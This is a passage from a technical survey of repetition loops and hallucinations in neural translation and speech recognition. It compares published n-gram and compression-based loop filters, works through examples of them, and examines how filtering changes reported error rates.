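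Nepali has much less training data than Romanian, but these results don't establish that scarce data leads to loops, because the models and their training data also differed in other ways. In the corpus-noise experiments by Raunak and colleagues, the kind of faulty sentence pair in the training data determined whether a model looped or wrote detached text. A similar difference could explain the results here, but nobody seems to have checked.

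The two kinds of failure leave different traces inside the model. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Romanian (mostly detached) | Nepali (mostly repetitive) |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the output | 92.0% | 26.4% |
| Source words that attention ignores | 99.2% | 28.7% |
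| Attention unlike that of good translations | 96.5% | 90.2% |

On Nepali, the first two detectors did worse than chance. About three times in four, a hallucination had a higher average probability than an ordinary translation, which self-reinforcement would produce. The second detector's result suggests that the decoder did not ignore the source while repeating itself, although a longer output also gives attention more chances to reach every source word. With only 30 cases, the exact percentages are uncertain.

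Some of the repetitive hallucinations were too mild to count as decoding loops, such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design" in the German set. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* reports that its best detector missed some repetitive hallucinations, and that counting repeated 4-grams also missed more than 90% of those. Most contained only one or two words repeated once.

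### One model, a hundred languages

Testing the same model on many languages helps show whether scarce data changes the type of failure. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* did this with M2M-100, a family of three Meta models that translate between 100 languages and were trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs collected from the web. It also tested SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest of the three. The models translated encyclopedia sentences from 32 languages into English and from English into each of those languages, which gives 64 directions.

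They used two detectors. The first flags a translation as detached if the source contributed unusually little to it. The second is the usual 4-gram test for repetition, which compares the translation with its source. Here, it exempts translations of acceptable quality. A phrase that occurs three times can trigger the test.

The table shows the share of translations that either detector flagged, averaged over directions with low, medium and high amounts of training data.

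| Model | Parameters | Low, mean | Low, median | Medium, mean | High, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The means for low-resource directions are several times the medians, so a few directions with extreme rates account for much of the total. Rates were higher for translation out of English than into it, averaging 6.2% and 1.8% for the smallest M2M model.

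Most hallucinations in the medium- and high-resource directions were repetitive, including nearly all of those into English. In low-resource directions, detached hallucinations made up a larger share. This reverses the pattern for Romanian and Nepali, so the amount of training data alone does not determine the type of failure.

Loops are probably more common in low-resource directions, even though they make up a smaller share of hallucinations there. The smallest M2M model's hallucination rate in medium-resource directions was 0.25%, so loops occurred there at no more than that rate. For loops to be less common in low-resource directions, they would have to make up less than 1.7% of hallucinations. The researchers plot the shares for each direction without giving an overall figure, but a share that small is unlikely. Scarce training data therefore probably made both failures more common and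 increased detached hallucinations more.

Detached hallucinations seem more closely tied to the training data than repetitive ones. When one M2M model failed on a sentence, another was more likely to translate it correctly if the failure was repetitive than if it was detached. The researchers also found toxic hallucinations that recurred for different source sentences and matched translations in the web data word for word.

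How a model is built and trained also affects how often it hallucinates. SMaLL100 hallucinated about five times less often than its much larger teacher in low-resource directions, though fewer hallucinations did not always mean better translations. Its decoder has 3 layers where the M2M decoders have 12, and its training data gave every language pair equal weight. The source also contributed more to its output. The researchers think a weak decoder has to rely more on the encoder, but they changed the decoder and the data together, so either could be responsible.

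The study also casts doubt on how far the 2019 results on domain shift apply to models with broad training. M2M models hallucinated no more often on medical texts about COVID-19 than on encyclopedia text. In the low-resource directions tested on both kinds of text, the smallest model's hallucination rate was 6.3% on the medical texts and 7.8% on the encyclopedia text.

### Language models as translators

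The same researchers tested ChatGPT in March 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They made small changes, such as misspellings, to English sentences and had it translate them into 31 languages. The conventional models often produced repetitive hallucinations in this test, but ChatGPT never did. It sometimes failed badly in other ways, such as by answering in the wrong language or refusing.

Smaller language models were less reliable. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, a prompt with one example translation. They counted outputs in which the model repeated a string until generation ended, which is close to the definition of a decoding loop.

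| Direction | Outputs that loop | BLEU, looping outputs | BLEU, outputs without major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.35% | 2.1 | 19.1 |
| English to Chinese | 1.46% | 2.1 | 29.5 |
| English to German | 1.41% | 12.6 | 25.9 |
| German to English | 0.18% | 6.1 | 36.7 |

The model looped four times as often when translating into Chinese as out of it, and eight times as often when translating into German as out of it. It learned mostly from English text, so its predictions were probably less certain when it wrote in another language. Only about 1.5% of the English-to-Chinese outputs looped, but they visibly lowered the BLEU score, which was 1.7 points lower for the whole set than for the outputs without major errors. All three languages have plenty of training data, so these rates aren't direct evidence of how often models loop in low-resource languages.

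Wang and colleagues also tried changing the model's computations directly. For Chinese-to-English translation, they added a vector representing the task to the model's internal values. This cut the share of outputs in the wrong language by 73% when the prompt contained no example translation, but when the prompt contained one, the share that looped rose from 0.35% to about 2%. Switching off neurons associated with repetition lowered the loop rate by less than a tenth. Results improved when they edited only the components that mattered in several translation directions.

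A more recent study covers much newer models but measures overall quality. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, ran 15 systems on 22 language pairs with 3,000 sentences each. They propose a proxy for how much training data a language had, the token activation rate:

TAR = (distinct vocabulary tokens used in a sample of the language) / (size of the vocabulary)

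For example, the Arabic sample used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3-4B's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had very low rates in nearly every model. For two models whose developers publish the language mix of their training data, languages with a larger share of the data tended to have a higher rate (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.67 over ten languages each).

Qian and Scherrer then correlated translation quality with this rate and with the distances between source and target language in the URIEL database. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings.

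| Predictor | Range of correlations with quality |
|---|---|
| Token activation rate | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Distance over all features | −0.57 to −0.35 |
| Distance in sentence structure | −0.59 to −0.18 |
| Distance in descent | −0.29 to −0.02 |
| Distance in sound system | −0.03 to 0.27 |

With 22 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation between quality and distance over all features is that strong for ten of the 15 models, and the correlation between quality and the token activation rate is that strong for 14. The strongest correlation with distance, −0.59, accounts for only about a third of the variation in quality. Qian and Scherrer correlated each predictor with quality separately, so the results cannot show whether distance matters when the amount of training data is the same. The kind of text also varied between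 pairs, and included talks and government documents.

They decoded at temperature 0, which favours loops, but did not report them separately from other errors.

### Reasoning in low-resource languages

Loops became less common in ordinary language models as the models grew and their instruction data improved. Pipis and colleagues note that severe looping has returned with reasoning models, and suggest that the large amount of backtracking in these models' training data encourages it. A model that reasons in a language that was rare in its training data faces this problem as well as the loops that unfamiliar input causes.

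Qian and Scherrer found that reasoning models wrote more reasoning tokens when translating into languages with a low activation rate, although the correlation was weak (−0.26). Some of the extra text could be loops. For Qwen3-4B, the language pairs with longer reasoning gained the most in quality over the version without reasoning, so most of its extra text was probably useful. For DeepSeek-V3.2, longer reasoning was associated with a loss of quality.

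Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, measured repetition directly. They gave Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters school-level mathematics problems in 17 African languages, with 250 problems per language. To keep the models from switching to English, they inserted an opening phrase in the target language at the start of the reasoning. Their measure is the repeat rate:

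RepeatRateₙ = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

A high 4-gram repeat rate does not prove that a model looped, because the rate counts any repetition. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens without repeating any 4-gram and then repeats an eight-token phrase 50 times. The 1,000 tokens contain 997 4-grams, of which 608 are distinct, so the repeat rate is 39%. If the model instead writes a 500-token solution with no repeated 4-grams and then copies it out once as a check, 500 of the 997 are distinct and the rate is 50%. Longer texts also tend to have higher rates.

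Liu and colleagues compared the original models with versions trained in two ways. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In the second, the model learned to imitate its own predictions from a run in which it could also see the problem and a solution in English. In their plots, which don't give exact values, the second method had the lowest repeat rate for every n-gram length and model size. It also raised the share of problems that the smallest model solved at least once in 12 attempts from 9.1% to 15.5%.

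The English text may have helped by giving the model stronger evidence of what the problem meant, which would fit the idea that weak grounding leads to loops. The training may also have taught the model to finish sooner and put its answer in the required format. The researchers did not plot English or another well-supported language for comparison, so their figures do not show that reasoning in African languages is more repetitive, though they cite earlier work that found repetition to be a common failure there.

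### Artificial dialects as a controlled test

To separate distance from the amount of training data, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, invented languages. A program takes text in a well-supported language, such as Hindi or German, and distorts it in a systematic way. Four dials, each a probability between 0 and 1, set how far the result lies from the original:

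- The sound dial replaces a sound with a similar one when it occurs between particular neighbours.
- The suffix dial changes common word endings.
- The function-word dial changes words such as articles and prepositions.
- The content-word dial replaces other words with invented ones that look plausible in the language.

A dial set to 0.3 gives each unit a 30% chance of changing. A unit that changes does so everywhere in the text, as it would in a real dialect. With some dials turned up, the German "Der Satellit wurde von einer Rakete" becomes "Tyh Satellit wurde vän einer Rakete".

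The researchers measured how much worse a model performs on the distorted text. If b is the score on the original text, s the score on the distorted text and r the score of random guessing, the loss is

loss = (b − s) / (b − r)

For translation, r is 0, so a fall in BLEU from 40 to 30 is a loss of 25%. With BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model with 7 billion parameters, the average loss grew roughly linearly with each dial setting. Word lists gave estimated dial settings for real relatives of the source languages, such as Occitan for French, and the losses on these languages followed the same trends.

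In *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the same program to create training data. They distorted 100,000 sentences in one well-supported language from each of six language families, fine-tuned models to translate the distorted sentences into English, and tested them on 49 real languages. For languages that the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M model had translated poorly, BLEU rose by about 4 points on average, compared with 0.4 points after the same training on undistorted text.

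They also tried the opposite approach, replacing words in the unfamiliar language with their equivalents in the well-supported language before translation. Replacing function words raised M2M's score by 4.3 points on average, while replacing content words raised it by only 0.5. Function words may therefore matter more for grounding than their meaning suggests.

Researchers could combine the two papers' methods in a controlled test of loops. No model can have seen an invented dialect before the experiment, so they could vary the distance while keeping the amount of training data at zero. They could then fine-tune copies of the model on different amounts of the same dialect to vary the data while keeping the distance fixed. At each setting, they would count loops with the 4-gram rule or a stricter one.

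Neither paper includes such a count in its main results. Both score output quality. The 2024 paper sorts translation errors into types, including hallucinations and outputs in the wrong language, but has no category for loops. The failure examples in *DialUp!* are mostly phrases the model left untranslated, and in one case it returned nothing.

The test would need a lot of text, because at the medium M2M model's rate of 0.11% for medium-resource directions, 2,000 sentences would contain about two hallucinations of any kind. Getting enough text is easier than for real languages, since the program can distort as much as researchers give it.

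The design has two other limits. The dials don't change sentence structure, which is one of the kinds of distance that best predicted quality for Qian and Scherrer. In both papers, the invented dialect is the input and the output is usually English, but LLaMA-2 looped more when it translated out of English. To find out whether models loop more when they write in a distant language, researchers would first have to teach them the invented dialect, with the same amount of training at every distance.

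## How an n-gram filter finds and removes a loop

A post-hoc n-gram filter deletes the extra copies in a loop using only the finished text. It does not need the input or the model, so it also works on the output of commercial services that return only text.

### The algorithm

The filter has two settings. N is the length in words of the longest unit it looks for, and k is the smallest number of consecutive copies that it treats as a loop. It then works in four steps:

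1. Normalise the text for comparison, for example by lower-casing it and removing punctuation, so that "And then we," matches "and then we".
2. At every position, take each unit of 1 to N words and count how many copies of it follow one another without a gap.
3. Ignore units with fewer than k copies. Among the rest, choose the one whose copies cover the most words. If there is a tie, choose the earliest, and then the shortest.
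4. Keep the first copy and delete the others. Search again until no unit qualifies.

```
remove_loops(text, N, k):
    words = normalise(text)
    repeat:
        best = none, best_cover = 0
        for each position i, from left to right:
            for L = 1 to N:
                c = consecutive copies of the L words starting at i
                if c >= k and c * L > best_cover:
                    best = (i, L, c), best_cover = c * L
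        if best = none: return words
        delete all copies in best except the first
```

With N = 4 and k = 3, three units qualify in this invented transcript: "We took the bus to the market, and then we, and then we, and then we, and then we, and then we walked home." The table shows the longest run of each.

| Unit | Starts at word | Copies | Words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| and then we | 8 | 5 | 15 |
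| then we and | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| we and then | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The filter selects "and then we" and deletes four copies, which leaves "we took the bus to the market and then we walked home". The second search finds nothing, so the program stops. A practical version compares the normalised words but deletes from the original text, which preserves capitals and punctuation.

The rule for ties matters when the number of copies is even. If "and then we" occurred six times and N were 6, the six-word unit "and then we and then we" would occur three times, and both units would cover 18 words. Choosing the shorter unit would leave one copy of the phrase, while choosing the longer one would leave two, and with k = 3 the next search would not remove the second.

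Some programs search from the longest unit down. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) do this in *ReasonXL*, a collection of reasoning texts in five European languages, as part of a training reward that penalises repetition. Their program only has to measure repetition, and searching in this order keeps it from counting the same run several times under different unit lengths.

### Words, characters or tokens

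Words are the natural unit in languages that put spaces between them, but a loop can also occur inside a single "word", such as "jajajajajajajajaja". In *S-DiverSe*, a collection of Spanish recordings of people with neurological conditions, López, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) first reduce any word of more than 15 characters that repeats internally to its base unit, then collapse repeated words, and finally collapse repeated phrases.

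Leaving out the word step can change the result. The word step turns "no no sé no no sé" into "no sé no sé", and the phrase step then shortens that to "no sé". The phrase step alone would give "no no sé". This longer text may be correct, because "no, no sé" ("no, I don't know") is an ordinary Spanish answer.

The three steps cut Whisper large-v3's word error rate from 36% to 22% on this collection. *FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition* (2026) applies the same steps to another recogniser, with smaller and less consistent gains.

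Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a filter can compare characters or first divide the text into words. Normalisation also depends on the language. The Persian system in *Error-Aware TF-IDF Retrieval-Augmented Generation for ASR Error Correction* (2026) standardises digits, spacing and an invisible character that separates letters within a word. Without this step, two copies that look identical can fail to match.

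Tokens are convenient when the text is already tokenized, as in training data or during decoding. But *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) points out that a detector that compares only neighbouring tokens can miss a repeated word made of several tokens. A five-token limit covers about four words of English, but may cover only one or two words in languages that the vocabulary splits into small pieces, which are the languages that models handle worst.

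### Consecutive or scattered repeats

The algorithm above requires copies to be adjacent. A scattered count includes every occurrence of an n-gram in the text, so it can detect repetition even when extra words separate the copies. However, it also counts ordinary recurring phrases, and its result depends heavily on n. *Suri* (2024), a study of long texts written by language models, counted a text as repetitive if an n-gram occurred in it at least three times. By this measure, 12% to 31% of the texts were repetitive with 5-grams, depending on the model, but only 1% to 5% were with 10-grams.

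Longer texts naturally repeat more n-grams, and measuring repetition within a fixed-length window removes this effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of speech models that can listen and talk at the same time, uses a 32-word window that moves forward 16 words at a time. For each window, it calculates the share of 4-grams that duplicate another one. It records the start of a failure when two successive windows reach 30%.

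A full window contains 29 4-grams, so at least nine must be duplicates. If a phrase of L words occurs m times in a row, with no repetition inside the phrase, the number of duplicate 4-grams is

L × m − 3 − L = L × (m − 1) − 3

The threshold therefore requires L × (m − 1) to be at least 12, which takes 13 copies of a single word, five of a three-word phrase, three of a six-word phrase or two of a 12-word phrase. Requiring fewer copies of longer phrases is sensible because people rarely say the same 12 words twice in a row.

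*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the scattered count. The same ten-token sequence must occur at least three times within 100 tokens, and the first three occurrences must be equally spaced, which suggests that the text is repeating in a cycle. The sequence can include several copies of a short phrase, so the rule also catches short loops. A three-token loop must run for at least 16 tokens to trigger the rule, ten for the first occurrence and three more for each of the next two.

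### The longest unit and the number of copies

A low k catches loops early but also removes repeats that the speaker actually said. The Persian system cuts any token sequence that repeats more than twice, so it would shorten a spoken "no no no". The system uses a language model to correct transcripts, and loops add to the processing and distort the word counts used to look up likely corrections.

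A list of exceptions can protect some intentional repeats. *DuTongChuan* (2019), an early system for simultaneous interpreting, removed repeats that Chinese speakers make unintentionally. The filter would have reduced a phrase that literally reads "one small square one small square" to a single copy, but the doubling means "one small square at a time". The developers therefore exempted every repeat that occurred more than five times in a large body of written text, more than 7,000 in total. This approach is harder to apply to languages with little written text, and it protects only repeats that someone has already recorded.

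*CAST*, the television captioning system, uses a higher threshold and looks at where the run occurs. It searches for units of up to 15 words that occur at least six times in a row, and separately for a single character that occurs at least five times. Longer runs must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- the phrase occurs eight or more times;
- the run begins after the first fifth of the transcript;
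- the run covers at least 70% of the words;
- a run of six copies begins after 60% of the transcript.

The filter would keep seven copies of a chant at the start of a long transcript, because they meet none of these conditions. A run of repeats that follows normal text looks more like a typical decoding loop, which often begins after a few correct words.

Gurgurov and colleagues set the highest thresholds. They delete a whole text if it contains 30 identical tokens in a row, or 15 identical consecutive n-grams with n from 2 to 5. Either run covers at least 30 tokens. Each language in their collection has more than 2.5 million texts, so even a small rate of false alarms would discard many usable ones. López and colleagues treat two copies as enough evidence of a loop, probably because loops are common on the impaired speech they work with.

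### Collapsing or truncating

After finding a loop, the filter can either collapse it to one copy and keep the text that follows, or truncate the output after the first copy. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses truncation. Its system uses a language model to correct transcripts of people whose speech is impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles, and removing loops keeps a few long outputs from distorting the system's error rate.

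Their algorithm checks phrases between a minimum length m and a maximum length M, and requires only two consecutive copies. It chooses among candidates by the rule in step 3. On the market transcript, it would return "we took the bus to the market and then we", without "walked home".

Truncation makes sense if the decoder never recovers, because any text after the loop is then unreliable. But a false alarm deletes much more text with truncation than with collapsing. If the minimum phrase length is one word, truncation shortens "I am very very tired, so please call my sister" to "I am very", while collapsing removes only the second "very". Setting the minimum to two or three words avoids this error but misses single-word loops.

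### Compression ratio, a detector without n

Compression programs such as gzip and zlib use Lempel–Ziv coding, which replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that repeated sequences determine how well Lempel–Ziv methods perform. Looping text therefore shrinks far more than ordinary text, so a program can use compression to detect a loop without choosing the length of the repeated unit.

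OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, uses this as a warning sign. If the text has a compression ratio above 2.4, Whisper decodes the audio again with a different setting. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition*, from a company that sells speech recognition, quotes the formula from Whisper's code:

compression ratio = (characters in the text) / (bytes in the text after zlib compression)

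One hundred copies of "emiti" with spaces make 600 characters, which zlib reduces to about 20 bytes, a ratio of about 30. Real outputs usually combine a loop with ordinary text. If ordinary text alone has a ratio r₀, and the loop makes up a share s of the characters and adds almost nothing to the compressed size, the ratio is approximately

r ≈ r₀ / (1 − s)

If r₀, the compression ratio of ordinary text, is 1.6, the ratio passes 2.4 once the loop makes up more than a third of the text. Gurgurov and colleagues also use compression, but they reject a text only if its ratio is at least 18 and it has at least 200 tokens. If their ordinary text has a ratio of 3, the loop has to fill five sixths of the output to reach 18.

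Very short outputs are harder to judge because zlib adds a few bytes to every file. Nine copies of "no" have a ratio of about 2.2, and ten are needed to exceed 2.4. The market transcript has a ratio below 2, so Whisper's rule would not flag it.

The script also affects the result. An Ethiopic letter takes three bytes, but the formula that Deepgram quotes counts it as one character. If 100 letters of ordinary Amharic take 300 bytes and compress to 150, their ratio is 0.67, and a loop would have to make up 72% of the output to reach the 2.4 threshold. If the formula counted bytes instead, the ratio would be 2, and the loop would have to make up only 17%. A single threshold therefore does not work equally well for all languages.

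*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) measures compression directly on a text's bytes, without dividing it into words or normalising it, so the method is easy to apply to any language. But any predictable text compresses well, and *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) warns that compression matches a count of copied content only when the predictability comes from copying. A dictated table or a list of similar addresses could also compress well.

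*LoopGuard* (2026) reduces this risk by flagging an output only if it has few distinct tokens for its length, compresses well, and runs close to the output limit. It inverts the compression ratio, dividing compressed size by original size, so a low value means more repetition.

### Published rules compared

The last column of the table shows whether each rule would flag the market transcript, which has five copies of a three-word phrase. For the rules that count tokens, I assume one token per word.

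| Rule | Repeated unit | Evidence required | What happens next | Flags the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| López and colleagues | Words, phrases, and parts of words over 15 characters | 2 copies in a row | Keep one copy | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Phrases of m to M words | 2 copies in a row | Cut everything after the first copy | Yes, if m to M includes 3 |
| *Error-Aware TF-IDF Retrieval-Augmented Generation for ASR Error Correction* | Any token sequence | More than 2 copies | Delete the excess | Yes |
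| Olufemi and colleagues | 1 to 4 words | 4 copies in a row, absent from the correct transcript | Count the loop | Yes |
| *CAST* | 1 to 15 words, or one character | 6 copies (5 for a character), and further conditions for longer runs | Decode the audio again | No |
| *Rewriting or Reweighting?* | 10 tokens | 3 equally spaced occurrences within 100 tokens, after at least 50 tokens of normal text | Keep the text for study | No |
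| *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* | 4 words, anywhere in the window | 30% duplicates in two successive windows | Record when the failure began | No |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 1 token, or 2 to 5 tokens | 30 copies, or 15 copies, or a compression ratio of at least 18 | Delete the whole text | No |
| *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* | None | Compression ratio above 2.4 | Decode the audio again | No |

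Only four of the nine rules flag a loop that any reader would notice, so published loop rates are hard to compare. The *CAST* rule flagged 55 of 9,001 television segments, or 0.61%, and Olufemi and colleagues found loops in 0.6% of Whisper-small's transcripts of African languages. The *CAST* rule requires more copies and accepts longer units, so the similar figures do not mean that the two systems loop equally often. The *WaxalNet* rule also needs a correct transcript, which is available during evaluation but not in ordinary use.

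### What slips through

Exact matching fails when the copies differ slightly. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) gives the example "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". No unit occurs three times in a row, so any rule with k of 3 or more leaves it unchanged. With k = 2, the algorithm above reduces it to "welcome to the new york city of new york", which still contains an extra "of new york".

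Longer n-grams are more fragile because changing one word alters every n-gram that contains it, up to three 3-grams or seven 7-grams.

Approximate matching can catch copies that differ by a letter or two. Fang and Zeng (2026), in *An Omnilingual-ASR-Based Speech-LLM System for the 2nd MLC-SLM Challenge*, merge variant forms of the same character and ignore capitalization, then remove a clause if it is identical to another in the same segment, contained in it, or at least 90% similar to it. This can also delete a real reply, such as "I think so" after another speaker says "yes, I think so", because the reply is contained in the earlier clause.

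Exact matching also fails when a loop contains a number that increases with each copy, as in "chapter 1 of the book chapter 2 of the book chapter 3 of the book". The scattered 4-gram count can miss this loop too, because only "of the book chapter" recurs. In a 32-word window, that makes five duplicates out of 29 4-grams, or 17%. Compression works better, because each new copy needs only a short reference and a new number. A filter could also replace every number with the same symbol before comparing, but it would treat a real numbered list as a loop. To handle numbers written as words, it would need a list of them for each language.

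An n-gram filter misses a loop if the repeated unit is longer than N. *WaxalNet* checks units of up to four words, so it misses a loop of "thank you very much indeed", however often it repeats. The 15-word limit in *CAST* covers most phrases but not whole passages. The masking experiment limits output to 440 tokens, enough for six copies of a unit of up to about 56 words in an English transcript. A repeated unit of 16 to 56 words could therefore fill the output without triggering the phrase rule. If the unit is longer, the output ends before the sixth copy is complete. The equal-spacing rule also misses long units, since a paragraph of more than 50 tokens cannot begin three times within 100 tokens.

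Any loop with fewer than k copies also survives. Raising N does not help with these, and lowering k removes more genuine repeats.

A repetition filter cannot detect invented text that does not repeat. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* found that the share of repeated 5-grams did no better than chance at separating hallucinated transcripts from the rest. The test used Whisper large-v3's transcripts from *HALAS*, where loops are rare. The researchers also trained a classifier on the three measures that Whisper uses to check its own output, including the compression ratio. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 23.6%.

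Even on recordings without speech, most invented text does not loop. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such clips, and it wrote text for 121,378 of them. Only 9.1% of those outputs contained loops. Their clean-up program therefore removes loops, then searches for phrases from a list of those Whisper often invents. "Thanks for watching", which is on the list, made up about a tenth of the hallucinations.

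## What filtering repairs and what it damages

An n-gram filter can delete words the model should not have written, but it cannot restore words the model left out. In the 12-word example from the first section, the model writes five correct words and then repeats a wrong one. Collapsing the loop lowers the WER from 833% to 58%, but the speaker's last seven words are still missing.

If the loop had started after the first word instead of the fifth, the raw output would still have scored 833%, because the score for a loop this long mostly reflects its length. The filtered output would have scored 92%, only slightly better than the 100% for an empty transcript. A large fall in WER is therefore weak evidence that a transcript has become usable.

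### Persian speech before and after filtering

Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues collapsed every immediately repeated n-gram in their Persian transcripts, with n up to 30, and then rescored the transcripts. The last column gives the median before filtering.

| Model | Mean WER before | Mean WER after | Median WER before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 36% | 36% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 44% | 40% |
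| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 232% | 101% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 420% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 586% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 889% | 58% | 50% |

The filter greatly improved the two Gemma models' scores, which now probably reflect their typical output more accurately. The two Qwen2.5 models scored about the same after filtering as an empty transcript would. They could barely transcribe Persian, and the loops had made this harder to see. Whisper large-v3 averaged 30% on the same clips.

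For every model, the filtered mean is within eight points of the unfiltered median. Someone who only wants to compare models can report the median without filtering the transcripts.

The filter also shortened outputs that the researchers had not counted as loops. They had flagged only 0.6% of the Qwen2.5-Omni-7B transcripts, and the rest had an average error rate of 198%. Making every flagged transcript perfect would have lowered the overall mean only to 197%, so most of the drop to 101% after filtering came from the unflagged transcripts.

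Gemini never looped on the 100 clips it transcribed, and filtering raised its error slightly. The filter could only delete other repeats, and it evidently deleted more correct words than wrong ones.

### Impaired speech before and after filtering

The most detailed comparison comes from López and colleagues, whose three-step filter treats two consecutive copies as a loop. They applied it to Whisper large-v3 and to Voxtral-Mini, which joins a version of Whisper's encoder to a language model. The recordings came from three datasets. TORGO contains English words and sentences read by people with cerebral palsy and by unimpaired speakers. NeuroVoz contains Spanish sentences and short monologues from people with and without Parkinson's disease. S-DiverSe contains Spanish speech from YouTube.

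| Test set | Voxtral-Mini before | Voxtral-Mini after | Whisper before | Whisper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, single words | 46.83% | 46.33% | 39.71% | 39.61% |
| TORGO, sentences | 16.13% | 12.00% | 13.02% | 11.83% |
| TORGO, all | 25.15% | 22.09% | 20.86% | 20.00% |
| NeuroVoz | 6.75% | 6.87% | 19.03% | 19.15% |
| S-DiverSe, motor neurone disease (ALS) | 46.32% | 22.96% | 38.16% | 21.99% |
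| S-DiverSe, Parkinson's disease | 24.26% | 23.91% | 24.88% | 20.34% |
| S-DiverSe, stroke | 39.73% | 39.73% | 92.61% | 36.28% |
| S-DiverSe, all | 40.43% | 23.73% | 36.43% | 22.01% |

The filter helped most where the models looped most, and it slightly worsened the scores on NeuroVoz. The NeuroVoz scores move in steps of about 0.06 points, which implies a test set of roughly 1,650 words, so the filter added about two errors per model. That is too few to prove anything, but it is what one would expect if a few speakers repeated themselves and the filter deleted repeats that both models had transcribed correctly.

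Some of the gains were also measured on very little speech. The stroke recordings total only 11 minutes, so a single long loop could explain most of Whisper's drop from 93% to 36%.

Filtering can change which model looks best. On S-DiverSe, an Omnilingual CTC model, which scored 33.56% without a filter, did better than both autoregressive models until they were filtered, when both overtook it. The filter also brought two open models close to Scribe v2, a commercial recogniser that scored 20.69% unfiltered.

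*FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition* describes a method that adjusts Voxtral-Mini's encoder to each speaker. On TORGO sentences, the adjusted model had a higher error than the original before filtering, 19.54% against 16.13%, but the two were nearly level after filtering, at 11.89% and 12.00%. On sentences, the method seems to have changed little except how often the model repeated itself. After full fine-tuning on impaired speech, Voxtral-Mini produced almost no repetition for the filter to remove, and filtering changed its TORGO error only from 10.97% to 10.90%.

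Filtering did not repair other fine-tuned models. With the filter applied, Whisper had a WER of 126% on S-DiverSe after López and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on TORGO and NeuroVoz, and 145% when they fine-tuned only the encoder. A WER above 100% requires insertions, so these models were adding many extra words that did not repeat exactly and consecutively. López and colleagues conclude that filtering worked better than fine-tuning on speech unlike the training data. The comparison supports this for their two models, but those models performed so poorly that outperforming them is not a demanding test.

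### Invented text that does not repeat

A list of known phrases can catch some of what a loop filter misses. Barański and colleagues use both in a clean-up program, which they report can lower the word error rate (WER) and is a good safeguard against problematic hallucinations.

A phrase list can miss invented text and delete real speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) built a list from one collection of environmental sounds and found that it could not remove invented text missing from the list. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 54% of large-v3's outputs on clips without speech exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known phrases, but so did roughly 18% to 22% of outputs on clips with speech from the same collection. Many of those speakers had presumably said "thank you" or "okay", and a filter that checks only the text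 would delete their words.

*HALAS* found loops in only 1.1% of outputs on average, so even a perfect loop filter would change about one transcript in 90, while nearly one in three contains invented words. These figures exaggerate how much rarer loops are than invented words, because the researchers chose the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. They stripped repeats from the outputs before measuring disagreement, so a clip could be chosen because of its hallucinations but not because of its loops.

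Another collection, without that particular bias, gives a similar result. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* gathered recordings on which Whisper had already failed, and 4,421 of them contained no speech. Large-v3 produced words for 99.9% of these but repeated a token six or more times in only 0.8%.

*HALAS* shows how WER can draw attention to loops rather than hallucinations. Canary-1B-Flash, a recogniser from Nvidia, had the highest WER (110.5%) and the highest loop rate (3.1%), but its hallucination rate was average at 30.4%. Filtering would probably lower its WER more than any other model's but leave nearly all of its invented text in place. Hallucinations also appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16. Even for the better recognisers, a language model rated more than a quarter of the invented passages severe.

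### Repeats that carry meaning

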